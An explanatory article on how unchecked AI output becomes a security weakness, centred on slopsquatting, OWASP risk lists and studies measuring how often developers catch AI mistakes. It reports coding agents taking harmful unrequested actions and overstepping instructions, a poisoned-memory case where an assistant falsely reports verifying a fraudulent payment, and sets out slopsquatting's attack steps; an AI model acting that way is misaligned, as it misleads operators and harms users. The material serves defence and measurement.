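# Relying on AI output without checking it: how model mistakes become security weaknesses

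## How an unchecked AI mistake becomes a security weakness

People rely on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, when they install software a model recommends, merge code it writes or open links it gives. Acting on a model's output counts as reliance whether or not anyone has checked it, and much reliance is sensible. It becomes overreliance when people rely on the output more than its accuracy and the stakes justify. Overreliance can weaken security because some model mistakes give attackers an opening. Many of the clearest examples come from software development, where a suggestion can become running code within seconds.

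### One invented package

A developer asks a coding assistant for a Python script that reads bank statements. The assistant writes a script that imports a package, which is reusable code that programmers install by name, and provides the command to install it. The package's name sounds plausible, but no such package exists. This is a hallucination, an output that names something nonexistent or asserts something false.

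The outcome depends on whether anyone has claimed the name in the registry, the public store from which the installer fetches packages (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). If nobody has, the installer reports an error and the developer loses a little time. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, counts this as the lucky case. But registries let almost anyone publish under an unclaimed name, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can claim one and upload malicious code. The installation then succeeds, the developer sees nothing unusual, and the attacker's code can run with access to any files and passwords the developer's account can reach. This tactic is called slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspellings such as gooogle.com. Attackers can do the same with web addresses. A phantom domain is one that a model invents for a real organisation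 and that an attacker has registered or could register.

An AI mistake harms security only if four conditions hold; otherwise, it is an ordinary bug. First, the mistake must be one that an attacker could exploit, which a wrong date in a comment is not. Second, the user must accept it. Third, it must reach a system that matters, such as a laptop that holds the company's credentials rather than a disposable test machine with no network connection. Fourth, an attacker must find the mistake and exploit it.

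The same chain applies to real, working code. An assistant might write a login page that passes every test but lets a visitor read the customer database. That page has a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not intend.

A user breaks the chain at the second condition by verifying the output, which means testing it against something other than the model's own assurance before acting on it. Looking the package up in the registry counts as verification, but asking the assistant whether it is sure does not. A developer who checks only that the package exists will catch the mistake before an attacker registers the name but not afterward, because the package then has its own page and installs cleanly.

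The second and third conditions can also merge when the tool is a coding agent, an AI system that runs commands, edits files and installs software as well as suggesting code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels of autonomy, from 0 (autocomplete) to 5 (an agent that starts tasks on its own), according to what the human still approves. At level 1 the developer decides whether to copy each fragment into the project. At level 3 the agent executes actions itself, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. The developer still supervises, typically through approval prompts, which ask a person to allow the agent's next action. At level 4 the agent works without step-by-step approval, and the person reviews only the finished outcome, such as a pull request (a proposed set of changes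 to a shared codebase). By the time a reviewer reads the pull request, the agent may already have run the command to install the invented package. Jha and colleagues point out that the same agent can operate at level 2 for one user and level 4 for another, because the levels describe a way of working.

### Mistakes an attacker can look up

An attacker usually needs some access to a company's private software to find a flaw in it, but can look for model mistakes without that access by using the same commercial assistants as the company. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, describes the method in *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in its list for LLM applications. Attackers question popular coding assistants and note the nonexistent package names that recur. They then publish malicious packages under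 those names in widely used repositories, and developers who trust the assistants' suggestions install them.

This attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites tests by the security firm Vulcan Cyber in which ChatGPT named at least one nonexistent package in its answers to over 80 of 227 Python questions. More important for an attacker, some of the invented names recurred across different uses and models. Errors are correlated when several models, users or checkers make mistakes on the same cases. An attacker who registers a name that three assistants invent can reach the users of all three with one upload.

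Slopsquatting has an advantage over typosquatting, an older attack in which the attacker has to guess which typing mistakes people will make. A slopsquatter can ask the model a few hundred ordinary questions and count how often each made-up package name appears.

In slopsquatting, the model makes a mistake without the attacker's involvement, and the attacker then exploits it. This differs from prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads.

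Predictable mistakes therefore enlarge an organisation's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system, even if the organisation has connected nothing new to the internet. Ji and colleagues add that a code-writing model with broad permissions inside a company enlarges the surface further, because the permissions that make the model useful also make it worth attacking.

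### The expected loss

A simple product puts the conditions together:

**expected loss = N × e × (1 − d) × x × L**

- N is the number of AI outputs that people use over some period.
- e is the share of those outputs that contain an exploitable error.
- d is the detection rate, the share of harmful mistakes that a check catches.
- x is the share of the uncaught errors that an attacker actually exploits.
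- L is the average loss per exploit.

Where an error ends up affects both e and L. An error on a machine with nothing worth stealing adds little to e, and a more sensitive machine raises L. The detection rate, d, is the share of flaws that review catches, which is easy to confuse with the share of outputs that someone reviews. A developer who reads every suggestion but misses nine flaws out of ten has a d of 10%.

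As a made-up example, suppose a company's developers use 10,000 AI outputs in a year, 2% of them contain an exploitable error, and attackers exploit 5% of the errors that nobody catches. The table gives the number of compromises for three situations.

| Situation | Outputs used | Exploitable errors | Errors the checks miss | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks catch 50% | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 5 |
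| Checks catch 15% | 10,000 | 200 | 170 | 8.5 |
| Checks catch 15%, twice the use | 20,000 | 400 | 340 | 17 |

If each compromise costs $50,000, also an invented figure, the expected loss rises from $250,000 to $425,000 and then to $850,000. The model is equally accurate in all three rows, so the whole increase comes from how much people use it and how well they check its output.

A better model lowers e, and the formula shows how much checking that improvement can replace. If a better model halves the error rate in the first row to 1% and the developers then stop checking altogether, they are back at five compromises. For a team that began with a detection rate of 90%, a drop to 80% is enough to cancel the same improvement, because it doubles the missed errors. The same small drop in detection rate therefore increases compromises proportionally more for careful users than for careless ones.

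Predictable errors raise x. In the first row, the checks miss 100 errors. If each is a different invented name, an attacker who registers five names reaches five installations, which is the 5% assumed above. If five names account for half of the 100 errors, an attacker who registers those five reaches 50 installations. That is ten times as many compromises with the same error and detection rates. A model's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and how strongly the errors cluster can matter more.

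All of these factors are averages, and multiplying them assumes that each can change while the others stay fixed. That assumption is doubtful for N and d in particular, for reasons psychologists identified before LLMs existed.

### Why people accept the output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the empirical studies of automation bias and of a related effect, automation complacency, which researchers had typically treated separately. Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The paper proposes a single model of both effects, based on attention.

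The bias can lead developers to make errors of commission, such as installing the invented package because the assistant named it, when a look at its registry page would have raised doubts. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as overlooking a flaw because the tool gave no warning.

The studies behind this account examined older automated and decision-support systems, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size for coding assistants. If the account does apply to coding assistants, the detection rate d should fall as N rises, because a developer who takes three times as many suggestions in an hour has less attention for each. The third row of the table, which combines heavier use with weaker checking, would then be close to the normal case.

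Ji and colleagues reported early signs of such a bias towards AI-written code. In a 2023 industry survey of 537 technology workers and managers, 76% said that AI code was more secure than human code. The survey measured belief, and people who believe this may still check the code. Ji and colleagues also reviewed behavioural evidence, which was mixed. In one experiment, students with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think it secure. Other studies found that using an assistant made no significant difference to security.

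### How security bodies have classified the risk

OWASP's first list of risks for LLM applications included *LLM09: Overreliance* (2023), which defined the risk as people or systems depending on LLMs "without sufficient oversight". In one of its scenarios, which is almost identical to the running example, a model suggests a nonexistent library, and a developer who trusts it brings a malicious package into the firm's software. The scenario doesn't explain how the attacker knew which name to use.

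In the 2025 list, "Misinformation" replaced "Overreliance" in ninth place, as the side-by-side comparison in HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* shows. Overreliance remained in the new entry as a related issue, which OWASP now described as excessive trust by users who fail to verify what the model produces. The package scenario now included a step it had lacked, in which attackers question assistants in advance. The entry also had a scenario with no attacker, in which a company offers an inaccurate medical chatbot, patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. The new title moved the emphasis from the person to the output, or from d to e in the formula.

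OWASP's wording is stricter than the definition of overreliance used here. It counts any failure to verify as part of the fault, but a person may reasonably skip checking a throwaway script that touches nothing of value. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Overreliance* is closer to the definition here, because its test is whether people treat output as correct "without appropriate checks". The centre also calls overreliance itself a vulnerability, though the term normally refers to software.

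The CSET report of November 2024 belongs to the same period and is best read as history. The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models 67 requests for C code, each designed to draw out a common weakness. They then checked the results with a static analysis tool, which inspects code for flaws without running it. Almost half of the snippets contained bugs, many of them potentially exploitable. Because the requests invited bugs and the results reflect how the models performed in early 2024, that share is not an estimate of e for a current model on everyday work. The report also observed that evaluations of coding models often test whether the code works but not whether it is secure, and this observation has held up better. Users can easily make the same omission. A developer who runs the bank-statement script and gets the right totals has learned nothing about what else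 the script installed. Ji and colleagues also argued that AI developers, large software producers and policymakers should share the burden of securing AI-generated code with individual users.

The human side of the problem returned as its own entry in December 2025, when OWASP published a separate list for agents. The ninth entry is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarise as confident, polished explanations that mislead operators into approving harmful actions. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attacker who corrupts an entry in a finance assistant's stored memory. The assistant then reports that it has verified the policy requirements and that a supplier payment is safe, and the operator approves the fraudulent payment. The attacker both causes the model's error and profits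 from it, so the case combines manipulation of the model with overreliance by the person. The evidence for this entry seems thinner than for some others on the list, because the launch post gives a real incident for six of the ten risks but not for this one.

In August, OWASP (2026) released its newest list of risks for LLM applications, which moves Misinformation from ninth place to seventh. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the definition is also broader and now covers false or misleading output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Another program can therefore act on an unchecked mistake without a person accepting it first.

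The new ranking also draws on incident data. The security vendor Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. This data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. The two differed most on Misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Invicti concludes that many teams still think of misinformation as a user believing a chatbot, when a wrong answer may now trigger a tool.

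That reading is plausible, but recorded incidents are an uneven measure. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to the effort companies spend on stopping it, so the counts partly reflect where defenders have concentrated their efforts. The category is also broad enough to include losses that involve no attacker. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports a vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer loses three hours as a result. The incident record is decent evidence that people and programs act on wrong outputs more often than security practitioners assumed, but much weaker evidence about x, the share of those errors that attackers exploit.

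## Measuring how much users check

The worked example above used made-up detection rates of 50% and 15%. Real ones are harder to come by. To catch a harmful mistake, a person has to examine the output that contains it and then recognise what is wrong, so the detection rate has two factors:

**d = share of harmful mistakes that someone examines × share of examined mistakes that the person recognises**

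Most published figures concern either the first factor or whether people doubt the output at all, which comes before it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and some measured only reliance. Scepticism does not always lead people to verify the output or stop them from relying on it. For example, a developer may distrust a package name, skip the registry page because a deadline is close, and install the package anyway.

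Surveys mostly record users' scepticism and whether they say they check, while usage logs record what they accepted. Watching people work can show where they miss a mistake. None of these methods gives d unless someone knows how many mistakes there were to catch, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Researchers can solve this by planting the mistakes themselves.

### What developers report

In October 2025, Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology workers who had used AI in their jobs within the past year. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) reports that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it (recording it in the project's history).

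Sonar's 96% and 48% figures both depend on which answers it counted. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point agreement scale. Only 4% completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, and the 96% is everyone else, including people who somewhat agreed. The 48% are those who completely agreed that they always check. Another 27% somewhat agreed, which probably means that they check most of the time. Only 14% disagreed, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of developers leave AI code unchecked.

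The statement also left "check" undefined, so a developer who runs the code once and one who reads every line could both agree completely. Sonar benefits from a wide gap between distrust and checking, because its products are meant to fill it. In its summary of the survey, Sonar says that users of its SonarQube tool are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code, but those users may differ from everyone else in many other ways.

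Some less prominent answers in the same survey are more informative about the second factor. 61% of respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. By their own account, many developers who check AI code will struggle to see the flaw.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked about specific practices, which leaves less room for interpretation. To review generated code, 63% of respondents compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs (displays of the lines added and removed) and 38% relied on automated tests. Most respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Only 20% said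 they logged or audited what their agents did.

The last figure matters because agents can do damage that never appears in the code. Wu and colleagues therefore compared how carefully the same people reviewed code and approved actions. Of the 105 people who said they carefully read most or all of their agents' code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of less careful code reviewers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. By type of action, the share who often approved without looking closely ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for contacting the internet or outside services. Careful code review is thus weak evidence that someone approves actions carefully. A developer may read every line of the finished bank-statement script, but that review comes too late if the agent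 has already installed the invented package with a command the developer approved at a glance.

Worry is also a poor proxy for how much users check. Respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often respondents had used agents. They do not claim that this knowledge makes people careless, because a single survey cannot establish causation. They also treat approval without close review as a habit rather than an error, because it can be reasonable for familiar, low-risk actions.

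Surveys like this now also risk collecting fraudulent answers, including some from bots or language models. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded many because they were completed implausibly fast, others because they were duplicates, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. The strict screening probably improved the data, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have removed some honest answers and kept some fraudulent ones.

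People asked about a single recent episode are less tempted to describe how they would ideally behave. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts by scientists who program, collected in the summer of 2025. Each scientist described one real task and how they had decided that the AI's output was acceptable. Of these accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

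Those last two figures are probably somewhat low, because the researchers counted only what people wrote down and classified ambiguous phrases such as "I tested the suggestion" as running the code. Even so, the pattern is bad for security, because a program that runs correctly can still be unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues also found no reliable link between people's confidence in their evaluation and the checks they reported. People were more confident when they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task. Asking a team "are you confident you checked this?" is therefore a poor way to find out what they did.

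### What approval records can and cannot show

Companies that run coding agents can see what users accept, so they don't have to rely on users, who can remember checking more than they did. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not explain the rise, which a different mix of users or requests could produce as easily as declining attention.

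Approval rate is a poor measure of how much users check, because most requests are safe and deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 9,990, or 99.9%, while someone who clicks yes without reading approves 100%. Rejections for ordinary reasons, such as the user wanting a different command or changing their mind, easily hide that difference of 0.1 percentage points.

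A checker can approve nearly every action and still catch most of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's automated checker did in tests. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced to reduce the number of prompts, a model decides whether each risky-looking action may go ahead. In a test on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, it approved about 99.6% of the harmless ones, a larger share than human users approve. In a separate set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it stopped 83%.

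An approval rate limits how high d can be only when dangerous requests outnumber rejections. If 6% of requests are dangerous and users reject 3% of all requests, they catch at most half of the dangerous ones. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, the same rejection rate is compatible with any value of d from 0 to 100%.

Anthropic compares the 97% with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject before work starts. The plan rejections are decent evidence that people read some of what the agent shows them, but weaker evidence that they ought to reject more commands. A plan covers a whole approach, which users may reject because of taste or scope, and a rejection seldom means that they have caught something dangerous.

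The logs also leave out actions that ran without an approval prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts. In those sessions, even an attentive user has no approval prompt at which to catch a mistake, and the sessions are not counted in the 97%.

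Users may be supervising in other ways, though. Anthropic can link the requests within a Claude Code session, so it can see when people interrupt the agent as well as when they approve its actions. Wu and colleagues cite those records as evidence that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often. A person who watches the agent work and stops it when it goes wrong may be checking more than someone who reads every fifth prompt. But users may interrupt mostly to avoid wasted effort. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

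Chat logs also miss some checking. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a working program, with conversations in which it did not. When people wanted an artifact, they gave more direction but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or ask the model to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). These drops don't show that people checked less overall, because the logs don't record tests that users run outside the chat, and programs are the outputs that people are most able to test there.

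Another approach is to look for harmful actions that users failed to stop. Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, a model grader found that 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested. This confirms that harmful actions get through approval prompts in real work. It doesn't show what share of harmful actions users catch, because Anthropic gives no matching count of those that users refused.

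### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic came closer to measuring d with a controlled study. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval had no harmful effect.

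The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both.

The design's strengths are that the number of dangerous commands is known, each tester saw only one, and it arrived among routine requests, much as it would at work. Its limits could bias the result in either direction. Testers with no codebase of their own at stake had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files could disappear, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were "clearly dangerous", so they were presumably easier to spot than a plausible package name, and 13.6% could well be too high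 for slopsquatting.

Testers may also have rejected some prompts without detecting a problem. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of prompts in everyday use, for all sorts of reasons. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at the same rate, some of the 143 rejections were luck. Removing them gives a detection rate of (13.6% − 3%) ÷ (100% − 3%), or about 11%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, so this correction uses a rate from a different group of people.

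The decline over a session is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic gives no counts for the early and late groups, so outsiders cannot calculate how precise the 17% and 5% are. It also does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized for each tester. If it was not, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Research on automation complacency would predict this decline, but the study does not prove that the same person gets worse over a session.

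The fall in detection also affects losses less than it seems to. The company in the earlier example has 200 exploitable errors a year, and attackers exploit 5% of the uncaught ones. It suffers 8.3 compromises a year at a detection rate of 17% and 9.5 at a rate of 5%. Detection falls by more than two-thirds, but compromises rise by only about 14%, because the testers were already missing most of the dangerous commands.

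Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results. It published them in the post announcing auto mode as the default for most subscribers, and the worse people do at approving commands, the stronger the case for that default. It also designed the study and published totals without the full list of commands. Anthropic was more guarded in its earlier post, saying that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in the August post it still recommends that people review changes to such systems themselves. Independent researchers should replicate the 13.6% result. Still, the true rate would have to be nearly four times as high for people to be catching half of the dangerous commands, and a choice of test that favored auto mode seems unlikely to account for all of that gap.

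### Watching people work

A detection rate does not show why a reviewer missed a mistake. The reviewer may not have looked at the line, or may have looked at it and seen nothing wrong. Eye tracking can partly separate these cases. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the gaze of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. Human developers had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. The same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others, so any difference in behaviour came from the label and not from the quality of the code.

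The researchers used two measures. Fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot, indicate how long a person spends processing a passage. Saccades are the jumps between fixations, and shorter jumps suggest closer reading. Participants fixated for longer on AI-labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage but made almost no difference for very short ones. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their saccades did not change, so this measure gives no evidence that they read it more closely.

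Khojah and colleagues could not determine whether the extra time helps, because they did not score how many of the planted faults participants found. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance. They cite earlier eye-tracking work in which longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs, so the label may raise d a little. The study more firmly supports caution about self-reports, since participants' descriptions of their own thoroughness differed from their eye movements.

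Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, found a similar gap at an earlier stage, when developers tell the assistant what they want. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them complete a coding task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The task descriptions contained no security requirements. Participants had just spent part of the session discussing security, which should have put it at the front of their minds. Yet at least 12 of the 14 included no security requirement in their first prompt. (The paper is inconsistent here, giving the number as 12 in one passage and as all 14 in others.)

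Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed, while reading the assistant's code for a profile-editing page, that it took the user's identity from the submitted form instead of the login session, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other finished the task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and the reply raised a denial-of-service risk he had not considered. Asking the model this way can turn up leads, but it does not count as verification.

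The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with output that had unaddressed vulnerabilities. At least one said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his actual job, so the study may understate how carefully these engineers work when the code matters. Years of experience and familiarity with AI did not predict who caught a problem, though with only two successes there was little chance of finding such a pattern. The sessions do show that people can know about a vulnerability without looking for it, so an interview or a training quiz, which measures only knowledge, is not enough to tell whether they check.

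### Wrong answers outside software

Researchers can plant errors more easily in experiments with the general public than in studies at work, because they control both the questions and the AI's answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and could consult an AI assistant that sometimes gave incorrect answers. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

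In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, Shaw told PsyPost for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The gap between those two rates is a better sign of checking than either rate alone, and it is small. Accuracy was about 46% without help, 71% when the assistant was right and 31% when it was wrong, so whatever checking people did was not enough to make up for the assistant's errors.

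The figures for following advice cover only people who chose to open the chat, who may be more trusting than average. Shaw and Nave report that in the third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each item improved their overall performance, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that feedback helped people tell helpful AI assistants from unhelpful ones. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant, and could revise each answer. The helpful assistants always argued for the correct answer, and the unhelpful ones always argued for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the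 helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the researchers found no real difference between the two.

These results can be reconciled. When an assistant is wrong every time, people can learn the pattern within a few rounds. Real assistants are usually right, so feedback mostly reinforces users' trust, and the occasional error is still hard to spot. In many security cases, users never get that feedback. A developer who installs a slopsquatted package sees a clean installation and a working script, and may take this as further evidence that the assistant is reliable.

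Neither experiment measures how often people verify answers in ordinary life. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, which ruled out the most useful check. They also chose hard questions, half of which had accuracy between 38% and 58% in a trial run, when guessing would give 50%. A developer can open a registry page in seconds, so d could be much higher for package names than for these questions, if the developer thinks to look. The experiments do show that people don't reliably notice a wrong answer from the conversation alone, and that still applies to package names.

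### How to measure a detection rate

None of these numbers can be used as a particular team's d, because its members, tools and stakes will differ. A team can measure its own d by planting known errors in its normal work. The steps below adapt Anthropic's design for ordinary use.

1. Choose one kind of output and one kind of harmful error, such as a destructive command in an approval prompt or a missing permission check in a pull request. A detection rate for one says little about the other.
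2. Make the errors harmless. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt. For code, the test should run in a copy of the project, or someone should stand ready to remove any planted flaw before it reaches real users.
3. Tell people that tests take place, but not when or in what form, and let chance decide where each error goes. Errors should be rare enough that people do not start hunting for them.
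4. Decide beforehand what counts as a catch. A reviewer who rejects a pull request because of its variable names has not caught the missing permission check.
5. Record how often people reject comparable outputs with no planted error. Someone who rejects 30% of everything will catch 30% of planted errors without any skill.
6. Count the catches, divide by the number of errors planted, and calculate an interval.

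The interval is needed because a different set of sessions would have given a slightly different count. For a 95% interval, the Wilson method works well even with small samples. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of planted errors and z = 1.96:

**centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

**half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

For Anthropic's test, p is 143/1,053 = 0.1358 and z²/n is 0.0036. The centre is (0.1358 + 0.0018) ÷ 1.0036 = 0.1371. The square root is 0.0106, so the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0106 ÷ 1.0036 = 0.0207. The interval runs from 11.6% to 15.8%. For the example company, with its 200 exploitable errors, the two ends of the interval give 8.8 and 8.4 compromises a year, so chance variation in the test hardly affects the estimated loss.

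Smaller tests are far less precise, as the same calculation shows for the sessions Bappy and colleagues watched and for two hypothetical team tests.

| Test | Caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planted command | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | 11.6% to 15.8% |
| Unstated security problems, Bappy and colleagues | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Small team test (made up) | 3 of 20 | 15.0% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
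| Larger team test (made up) | 30 of 200 | 15.0% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

The second rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 40%, so its similarity to the first means almost nothing. A team that plants 20 errors can learn that it misses most of them, but not whether it catches one in ten or one in three.

The formula assumes that each planted error is an independent trial. Anthropic met this assumption by showing each tester one command. If ten people each see 20 planted errors, the team has 200 results, but a careless member's 20 results will be similar. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 200 results provide about as much information as 69 independent ones.

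If the planted errors don't resemble the team's real ones, the estimate of d can be off by more than its confidence interval suggests. Suppose a team catches 60% of blatant errors and 5% of subtle ones, and four in five of its real errors are subtle. Its true d is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. A test with equal numbers of each type would give 32.5%, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around that wrong figure. The safest source of test errors is the team's own record of mistakes that reached users, supplemented with errors that current models are known to make. It is best to report the rate for each type separately, then combine the rates, weighting each by how often that type occurs in real use.

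A single measurement also goes out of date, because models change, the volume of output grows, and people who have just been tested are likely to be more alert for a while. Repeating the test with fresh errors of the same difficulty shows whether d has fallen, but small changes take large samples to detect. A team needs about 100 independent planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, and nearly 700 for a fall from 15% to 10%. Most teams will do better to plant a few errors every week and pool the results by quarter. If they also record how many outputs each person had already handled that day, they can see whether their reviewers tire, as Anthropic's testers seemed to.

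## Checking package names, repositories and web addresses

Anyone can check in seconds, without security training, whether a package exists, but this check won't catch a name that an AI model invented once an attacker has claimed it. Other checks work better, and how much effort they deserve depends on how often models invent names and how often attackers claim them. Researchers have measured both for packages and have begun to do so for code repositories, add-ons for AI agents and web domains.

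### How a slopsquatting attack works

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces it to a conversation about the error logs of package registries. A registry can log failed requests for packages that don't exist, so its logs show which invented names developers try to install. Attackers don't normally see those logs, so they sample the models for invented names instead.

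Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, divides the attack into six steps:

1. The attacker asks one or more models a large number of programming questions, collects the package names in the answers and keeps those that are missing from the registry.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under each chosen name. Anyone with an email address can do this on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.
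3. Later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, for code.
4. The answer refers to the invented name, in an install command or in the code itself.
5. The developer's installer finds the name in the registry and fetches the attacker's package.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine. Python and JavaScript packages can both run code while they install, so this can happen before the developer has run a line of the script.

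The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or break into the AI company's systems. Publishing is free, so the main cost is the sampling in step 1. Churilov estimates that about 200,000 answers from five models cost $1,160.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, had already tested whether people would install such a package by publishing a harmless one as huggingface-cli, a name that models had suggested. The mistake was believable because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distributed a command-line tool called huggingface-cli inside a package with a different name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, cite Lanyado's work as proof that the attack is viable, since people downloaded the test package and other software came to depend on it. They decided against running a similar test because it would have misled users and might have broken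 the registry's rules. Their decision was reasonable, but it leaves step 5 poorly measured.

### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues' 2025 USENIX Security study is the usual baseline for how often models invent package names. They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not in the package registries' January 2024 lists. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run.

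To test whether invented names recur, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced one, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore repeat each question a few times and keep only the names that recur. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, reduced the inventions somewhat. Settings that stop the model from choosing unlikely words did not help, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most likely answer.

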